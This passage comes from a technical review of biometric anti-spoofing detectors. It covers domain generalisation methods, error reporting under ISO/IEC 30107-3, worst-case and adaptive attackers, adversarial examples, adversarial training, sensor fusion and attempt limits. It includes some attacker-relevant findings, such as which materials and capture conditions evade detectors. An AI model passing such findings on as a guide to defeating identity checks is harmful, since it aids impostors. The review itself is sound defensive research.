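MixStyle did better on aerial photographs. In *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, it raised mean average precision on unseen datasets from 66.5% to 69.5%, and the paper's own variant reached 71.0%. A network trained on data from the target domain reached 95.4%, so MixStyle closed about a tenth of the gap. Style augmentation helped least in the test involving AID, which already mixes several sensors and resolutions and so overlaps more with the training styles. If detectors follow the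 same pattern, MixStyle will help less when a company's training data already cover many phones.

For faces, Sun and colleagues' results give a rough scale for judging Fang and Damer's MixStyle experiment. Both groups trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on MICO, with average HTERs of 17.2% and 17.4%. Sun and colleagues' average had a standard deviation of 1.3 points over the last ten epochs. Random-shuffle MixStyle improved Fang and Damer's average by 0.9 points, which is within that fluctuation, while class-guided MixStyle improved it by 3.3 points, which is well outside it. However, results could vary more between training runs than between epochs of one run, and Fang and Damer report only one figure per target. The gain from class guidance is probably real for this network, but its size is uncertain. HTER also fell by only 1.8 points on Replay-Attack, the worst target, where improvement mattered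 most.

### Reporting errors under ISO/IEC 30107-3

The international standard for testing PAD, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (second edition, 2023), prescribes how to measure and report errors but sets no pass mark. Fang and Damer take their definitions of APCER and BPCER from a 2016 draft and, like most papers on MICO, report only the average of the two.

Under the standard, a laboratory calculates APCER separately for each kind of attack instrument and reports the highest value among instruments that take comparable effort to make and use. Most research papers pool all attacks instead. Suppose a detector accepts 3 of 300 prints, 5 of 100 tablet replays and 8 of 20 cut photos. The pooled rate is 16 out of 420, or 3.8%, but the separate rates are 1%, 5% and 40%. An attacker who knows this will use a cut photo. If the three instruments take similar effort, the laboratory should report 40%.

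BPCER should be reported separately from APCER because a vendor can always lower APCER by rejecting more owners. The standard also has separate rates for inputs that get no response. If a detector abstains on 30% of faces, for example, the evaluation should report that share as well as the error rates on the rest.

Classifiers look worse when one error rate is fixed than when they are scored by HTER. With one rate fixed at 5%, the other averaged about 36% for SA-FAS and about 41% for ordinary training over the four MICO targets. Their HTERs of 14% and 17% look much closer to usable.

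### A sounder test

A better experiment would imitate what a company has to do before a launch. For each target dataset:

1. Choose the settings and the number of epochs by leaving out one source dataset at a time, then retrain on all the sources.
2. Set the threshold on source recordings that the network has not trained on, for example at a BPCER of 1%, and freeze it.
3. Run the detector once on the target and report both BPCER and APCER, with APCER for each kind of attack.
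4. Report separately the APCER at a BPCER of exactly 1% on the target, and label it as the result with a recalibrated threshold.
5. Repeat the final training with at least five random seeds, and give the spread as well as the average.
6. Give the result for the worst target dataset next to the average.

In step 2, scores from a dataset left out of training are more reliable, because a network tends to be overconfident on datasets it trained on. If the three left-out datasets need very different thresholds, that is an early warning that no single threshold will work on a new camera. The difference between steps 3 and 4 shows how much of the error a company could remove by collecting bona fide faces on the new device.

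Confidence intervals should come from resampling people rather than frames. A test of MixStyle itself needs a baseline with the same backbone, image augmentation and number of tuning attempts.

With ten combinations of settings, step 1 takes 30 training runs per target, and five final seeds bring the total to 35. Four targets then need 140 runs for MixStyle and another 140 for the baseline. A university laboratory can easily manage this for a ResNet-18 on datasets this small.

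## What happens when attackers adapt

The prints and screens in the MICO datasets were fixed before anyone trained a detector on them. A real attacker can try several lights, buy a different mask or study the detector, and keep whatever works. A method that lowers the average error across cameras may do little against such an attacker.

### Average and worst-case risk

Let m(c) be the share of attacks that a detector misses in capture condition *c*, and p(c) the probability of that condition. The average risk is:

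R_avg = Σ_c p(c) · m(c)

If the attacker can choose the condition, the risk is instead:

R_max = max over c of m(c)

Suppose there are ten equally common capture conditions, and the detector misses 2% of attacks in nine of them and 40% in the tenth. An attacker who picks a condition at random each time succeeds in (9 × 2% + 40%) / 10 = 5.8% of attempts. One who knows to use the tenth condition succeeds in 40%. Over ten independent attempts, the informed attacker has a 1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 45% for the random attacker.

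Real tries are rarely independent, because the detector tends to give the same answer for the same print in the same light. If it always accepts four prints in ten and never accepts the other six, trying one print ten times is no better than trying it once. If the attacker tries ten different prints instead, the chance that at least one is accepted returns to about 99.4%.

The average miss rate can fall while the maximum rises. If a new training method lowers the miss rate from 2% to 1% in the nine ordinary conditions but raises it from 40% to 45% in the tenth, R_avg falls from 5.8% to 5.4%. A benchmark table that reports R_avg would show an improvement, although the informed attacker, who chooses the tenth condition, now succeeds more often.

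MixStyle trains on the average loss over randomly mixed styles. If one style in a hundred causes the network to misclassify, that style supplies only about a hundredth of the training examples. CF-PAD makes training more varied, which can only approximate a worst-case objective and does not guarantee performance under the condition an attacker would pick. Adversarial style augmentation searches for difficult cases, but only among changes in feature statistics.

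An attacker can also choose the attack instrument *a*, such as a print or a mask, and a fine alteration δ designed to mislead the network:

R_max = max over c, a and δ of m(c, a, δ)

Each extra option can raise this maximum but never lower it. Domain generalisation mainly addresses *c*.

### Choosing the capture conditions

An attacker with a stolen phone controls the room, the light and the distance to the camera. With a banking app, the attacker may also be able to choose the phone model. An attacker facing a fixed door camera has fewer options, but can still come at night.

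The fingerprint detectors that Grosz and colleagues tested did far worse on some unseen readers than on average, so an attacker who can choose the reader can gain a large advantage. Domain generalisation helps against such an attacker if it improves the worst condition as well as the average. CF-PAD improved both on MICO, but MICO's four datasets cover very few of the conditions an attacker could create, and the true worst-case error rate may be much higher than the one measured.

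An operator can also reduce the attacker's options by supporting only phone models it has tested and asking for another picture when the first is too dark or blurred. As with any abstention, this helps only if the attacker cannot then use a weaker fallback.

### New attack instruments

*Domain-Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing with Unknown Attacks* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents DGUA-FAS, a detector designed to handle a new camera and a new attack instrument at the same time. Its main network, a small transformer, sorts images into K + 1 classes, one for bona fide faces and one for each of K known kinds of attack. A second network with the same structure is trained to reproduce the main network's intermediate features, but does so imperfectly.

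DGUA-FAS uses these imperfect copies as stand-ins for unknown attacks. If a training image passes through the imitator's early layers and then the main network's later ones, the resulting features lie fairly close to a known class. If it passes through the imitator alone, they can lie further away. The main network trains on both with softened labels:

ŷ = (1 − α) · y + α / (K + 1)

Here *y* is 1 for the original image's class and 0 for the others, and α is 0.5 for near copies and 1 for far ones. With prints and replays as the known attacks, K is 2. The target for a far copy is one third for each class, and the target for a near copy of a print is two thirds for print and one sixth for each other class. These targets train the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar features instead of confidently accepting them, and the imitator is not needed once the detector is trained.

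Hong and colleagues trained DGUA-FAS on MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD and OULU-NPU and tested it on CelebA-Spoof, which adds paper masks. They also trained it on all four MICO datasets and tested it on WMCA, which adds glasses, mannequins and several kinds of mask.

| Method | HTER on CelebA-Spoof (%) | HTER on WMCA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAS | 24.6 | – |
| DiVT-M | 25.1 | 22.4 |
| DGUA-FAS | 21.4 | 20.6 |
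| SDA-FAS, with unlabelled target images | 18.9 | – |

DGUA-FAS did best among the methods that used no target data, but its error rates were still above 20%. Both test sets contain prints and replays as well as masks, and HTER pools all attacks, so the miss rate for masks alone could be much higher.

It is also unclear how much the simulated attacks help against new instruments. They lowered the average HTER on MICO from 9.3% to 7.1%, but MICO contains only prints and replays. The CLIP detector with patch prediction was trained on the same three datasets and simulated no unknown attacks, yet its error on CelebA-Spoof was about half that of DGUA-FAS.

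The 2025 nylon mask dataset from Manasa and colleagues provides a separate test. It includes masks worn over the face, on the back of people's heads, and on both sides of mannequins' heads. It has 51,218 attack images from 25 wearers and three mannequins, and 3,760 bona fide images of 100 people. Manasa and colleagues tested four versions of each detector, training each version on three of these four datasets, OULU-NPU, MSU-MFSD, Replay-Attack and CelebA-Spoof. The table shows the mean EER over the four versions, in per cent.

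| Detector | Person's face | Back of person's head | Mannequin's face | Back of mannequin's head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-PAD | 1.95 | 6.28 | 6.66 | 6.23 |
| DGUA-FAS | 3.39 | 4.43 | 4.15 | 3.39 |
| FLIP | 9.07 | 5.89 | 15.67 | 14.87 |
| LMFD, which separates image frequencies | 12.57 | 9.19 | 12.51 | 11.12 |
| GAC-FAS | 17.41 | 28.40 | 20.00 | 20.18 |

CF-PAD has the lowest error for masks worn over the face. But its error more than triples if the attacker can choose among all four options, whereas DGUA-FAS's error never exceeds 4.43%. DGUA-FAS would probably be safer against such an attacker. The comparison is approximate because EER uses a different threshold for each column.

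The choice of training data can matter as much as the method. GAC-FAS did very well on MICO, but its error on masks worn over the face had a standard deviation of 20.8 points across its four versions. One version may have failed almost completely, since three errors near 7% and one near 49% would produce the reported mean and deviation.

All of these masks came from one online seller, and nobody adjusted them in response to a detector. The study also did not test whether the masks would pass face recognition, which an impostor would need to do. The results therefore show how the detectors handle one new attack instrument, but they don't measure performance against an attacker who tries several and keeps the best.

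### Inputs optimised against the detector

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. For an input *x* with correct label *y*, the alteration δ aims to achieve:

max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here *f* is the network, L its loss and ε the largest alteration allowed.

A threat model defines what the attacker knows and can change. A white-box attacker knows the network and its weights, whereas a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. A digital alteration changes the image data after capture, so the attacker has to tamper with the phone or app. A physical alteration, such as a printed pattern, has to remain effective when photographed, but the attacker can simply present it to the camera, as in any other presentation attack.

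Small alterations to an image can be enough to change a detector's decision, as a linear detector shows. If its score is z = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ and no pixel value changes by more than ε, the score can change by up to ε · Σᵢ|wᵢ|. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If ε is 0.01 and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001, the score can rise by 1.5, which would raise the probability of "bona fide" from 30% to 66%.

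In *Exposing Fine-Grained Adversarial Vulnerability of Face Anti-Spoofing Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested their detector on digitally altered images from CelebA-Spoof. It made almost no errors on unaltered images, but misclassified most images under most of the standard white-box attacks. Attacks that also used learned maps of live and fake evidence succeeded more often.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AdvFAS*, considered only alterations to fake faces, because making a live face look fake does not help an impostor. They tested three published detectors with white-box attacks on two datasets. The attacks nearly always succeeded against two of the detectors. Against the third, which had won a competition on detecting realistic masks, they succeeded more than 70% of the time on both datasets.

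MixStyle training does not cover most of the alterations an attacker can make. After the first residual block of a ResNet-18, a face crop has 200,704 feature values, and MixStyle varies only the mean and standard deviation of each channel, 128 statistics in total. It never trains the network on alterations that change the pattern across positions but leave those statistics the same. A detector may therefore tolerate a new phone's colours and still fail when an attacker combines thousands of tiny changes.

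### Testing a defence against people who know it

Defences against adversarial examples often look strong when researchers test them only with existing attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it within the threat model. If the developers change the defence, the attacker must be allowed to respond to the new version.

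The same paper recommends recording the most successful attack on each input, not just the most successful attack overall. Suppose attack A fools a detector on 30 of 100 inputs and attack B on 25 others. The stronger attack alone succeeds 30% of the time, but someone who can use either succeeds 55% of the time. With m(a, i) equal to 1 if attack *a* works on input *i* and 0 otherwise, the two figures are:

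max over a of (1/n) Σᵢ m(a, i) = 30%

(1/n) Σᵢ max over a of m(a, i) = 55%

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the original papers included adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented every defence. They reduced accuracy substantially below what the developers had claimed, in most cases to the level of an undefended network.

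Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, or had optimised a quantity that poorly predicted whether the attack would succeed. The successful attacks needed no new technical tools and were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences. An automatic test suite can therefore expose a weak defence but cannot show that a defence is strong.

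An adaptive test of a detector needs people who know the network, its training data, its threshold and any extra checks, and who have time to look for weaknesses. It should include physical attacks, since a detector may resist changes to pixels and still accept a new kind of mask.

### Evidence from domain generalisation

Some results suggest that varied training also helps against adversarial examples. *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) adds images from a generative model to the training data. Networks trained this way on photos, paintings and cartoons classified adversarially altered sketches more accurately than networks trained with ordinary augmentation or Mixup. However, the attacks were standard ones, and accuracy under attack also depends on how well each network recognises unaltered sketches.

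A separate defence can add much more robustness. *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) added its robustness method to DecAug, a domain generalisation method, and tested the combination on PACS. Robustness improved significantly and accuracy on unaltered images stayed good, so DecAug alone had left much of the problem unsolved. In the paper's tests of different architectures, adding the method raised one network's accuracy under attack from 5.5% to 50.5%.

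Protection against adversarial examples does not automatically make a classifier robust to other changes either. *Generalist++* (2025) distinguishes adversarial perturbations from shifts in style, background or image quality. It uses CIFAR-100-C, a set of artificially damaged photos, to test networks trained on adversarial examples. Including ordinary images in that training raised accuracy from 42.1% to 46.4% for the larger of two networks, but by only one point for the smaller.

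Domain generalisation can also help a separate detector recognise altered inputs. In *Domain Generalization and Feature Fusion for Cross-domain Imperceptible Adversarial Attack Detection*, Li, Angelov and Suri (2023) trained such a detector on three collections of object photos and tested it on a fourth. They paired its feature extractor with classifiers from different datasets, and its classifier with different feature extractors, so that neither part depended on a counterpart from a single dataset.

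| Test | Li and colleagues, accuracy (%) | Best earlier method, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset, known attack | 72.5–76.3 | 59.2–66.9 |
| New dataset and new attack | 69.5–73.8 | 55.2–63.3 |

The ranges cover three kinds of attack. Without cross-domain training, average accuracy fell from 74.6% to 61.8%. The improvement over the best earlier method on one attack is given as 25.9% in the text, but the table shows 76.3% against 66.9%, a gain of 9.4 points.

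Even with this gain, the attack detector is wrong about a quarter of the time, and the accuracy figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. The attacks were also fixed, with the same range of strengths in training and testing. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time, as an adaptive attacker would.

None of these studies tests a MixStyle-trained detector against an adaptive attacker. The closest is the nylon mask test of CF-PAD, which uses class-guided MixStyle, but every detector faced the same masks, so the attack was not adapted to CF-PAD. A suitable test may exist elsewhere. Without one, MixStyle's results on new cameras are no evidence of security against an adaptive attacker.

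### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains the network on altered inputs:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. This objective takes the worst case only over the alterations allowed in training. It averages over the training inputs and does not cover new masks. The search for δ during training is approximate, so the network may resist the alterations found during training but fail against those found by a stronger search.

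*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) combines adversarial training with domain generalisation by altering images from the source domains and testing on an unseen one. According to the paper, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A PAD system would then reject more owners or accept more prints.

In tests on faces, Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training raised PatchNet's accuracy on altered attacks from about 5% to 97% or more, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92% to between 54% and 74%.

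Some of their other networks appear to have failed in training. Several correctly classified about 21% of unaltered images and nearly all altered attacks, while others scored 79.27% on unaltered images. The two figures add up to about 100%, which would make sense if about 21% of the unaltered test images were bona fide. A network with 21% accuracy would then be accepting almost every unaltered face, including ordinary prints and masks, and one with 79.27% would be rejecting almost all of them. These results probably exaggerate how much adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

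AdvFAS tries to avoid that cost with a second output, the corrector. The ordinary detector gives a score *f* and the corrector a number *g* between 0 and 1, and the final score is:

ES = f · g

Training pushes ES towards 0 when the detector wrongly accepts an attack and keeps it close to *f* when the detector is right. Since *g* is at most 1, ES cannot exceed *f*. The corrector can therefore turn an acceptance into a rejection but cannot accept an owner whom the detector has rejected, although the paper's theory assumes that it can.

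With a ResNet-18, AdvFAS classified 90% of unaltered images and 98% of altered attacks correctly. When Chen and colleagues tried four adaptive attacks on the detector and corrector together, the average of the two accuracies stayed at 70% or more. But if accuracy on unaltered images remained near 90%, an average of 70% would mean that half of the altered attacks succeeded. Chen and colleagues designed these attacks themselves, and the experience of Tramèr and colleagues suggests that outsiders might find stronger ones.

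A defence against one attack can make a system more vulnerable to another. In a physical test with printed glasses on a mask, the AdvFAS defence raised accuracy from 20% to 88%. But it lowered accuracy from 93% to 78% on 3D face coverings designed to fool face recognition, a loss that a company testing only the glasses would miss.

### Extra sensors

An attacker may find it harder to imitate skin for two sensors than for one. Kolberg, Gomez-Barrero and Busch (2020), in *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Methods*, used a device that photographs a finger at four short-wave infrared wavelengths and records how laser light scatters over one second. Skin of all tones reflects these wavelengths similarly, but many artificial materials reflect them differently. The laser can also reveal blood flow.

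The dataset contained 24,050 recordings and included 45 kinds of attack instrument. The combined detector gave 16% of the weight to a laser network and 84% to an infrared one. When trained on every kind of instrument, it missed 1.81% of attacks at a threshold that wrongly rejected 0.2% of bona fide fingers.

The two sensors missed the same attacks more often than chance would predict. At that rejection rate, the laser network missed 145 of 2,990 attacks and the infrared network missed 117. If their errors were independent, both networks would have missed about six of the same attacks, but they both missed 23. Multiplying the two error rates would therefore overstate how secure the combination is.

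Kolberg and colleagues also left whole groups of instruments out of training. The combined detector still caught every opaque overlay, but it missed about 11% of transparent overlays, compared with 9% for the best single network. In a group that included modelling clay, the combined detector missed 66 of 327 attacks, or 20%. All 66 were among the group's 116 clay attacks, so it missed 57% of those. Clay of one colour reflects the four infrared wavelengths almost exactly as skin does. An attacker who discovered this would get past the detector far more often than the group's 20% miss rate suggests.

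Extra sensors would also be difficult to build into a phone, because the prototype is a closed box that takes two to four seconds per finger. Sensors offer less protection if the attacker can alter their data digitally. CMFL, which combines colour and depth images, is one of the detectors that Chen and colleagues fooled almost every time.

### Limits on attempts

Limiting attempts lowers an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding, but it works well only if each try is unlikely to succeed. The table shows the chance of at least one success in independent tries, using the miss rates from the earlier example.

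| Success per try (%) | 3 tries (%) | 5 tries (%) | 10 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 18.3 |
| 5.8 | 16.4 | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| 40 | 78.4 | 92.2 | 99.4 |

The informed attacker still succeeds 78% of the time with three tries. For the chance of at least one success in five tries to stay below 5%, the success rate per try has to be about 1% or less in the attacker's chosen condition.

A limit on login attempts also makes it harder for an attacker to learn from the detector's output, especially if the system reveals only whether the login succeeded and not the score. But an attacker who owns the same model of phone can practise on it without using up the victim's attempts. A limit on each account does little against someone who tries a few times on each of thousands of accounts, so the operator also has to monitor failures across accounts.

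Strict limits on attempts are easier to tolerate when the classifier is robust to new cameras. With a BPCER of 12% and independent attempts, an owner fails three times in a row 0.2% of the time. If a new phone raises BPCER to 50%, that rises to 12.5%, and the operator will be under pressure to allow more attempts. MixStyle could therefore improve security indirectly if it lowers BPCER on new phones without raising APCER.

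### Retraining on new attacks

When investigators find a new attack instrument, the operator can record examples of it and add them to the training data. This supplies the missing attack evidence, which mixing the styles of old attacks cannot do.

Kolberg and colleagues found that training on related examples can help, though not equally for every material. After training only on complete false fingers, their combined detector missed 21 of 107 transparent gelatine overlays. When the training data also included opaque and semi-transparent overlays, it missed four. The addition made almost no difference for transparent silicone, where the detector missed 53 of 157 overlays before and 50 after. An operator would probably need recordings of transparent silicone itself.

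Retraining always comes after the attack, and the attacker can then change materials again. How long the detector remains vulnerable depends on how quickly the operator notices the fraud, obtains the attack instrument, records it with several phones and distributes an update. Adapting the detector automatically to live traffic could be faster, but it would let attackers influence the training data.

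New recordings should include bona fide faces or fingers captured with the same devices and in the same rooms as the attacks, so that the classifier doesn't learn to separate the two by camera differences. After each update, the operator has to repeat the tests with the old attack instruments and let the testers adapt their attacks to the new version, since a change that blocks one mask may make another easier to use.
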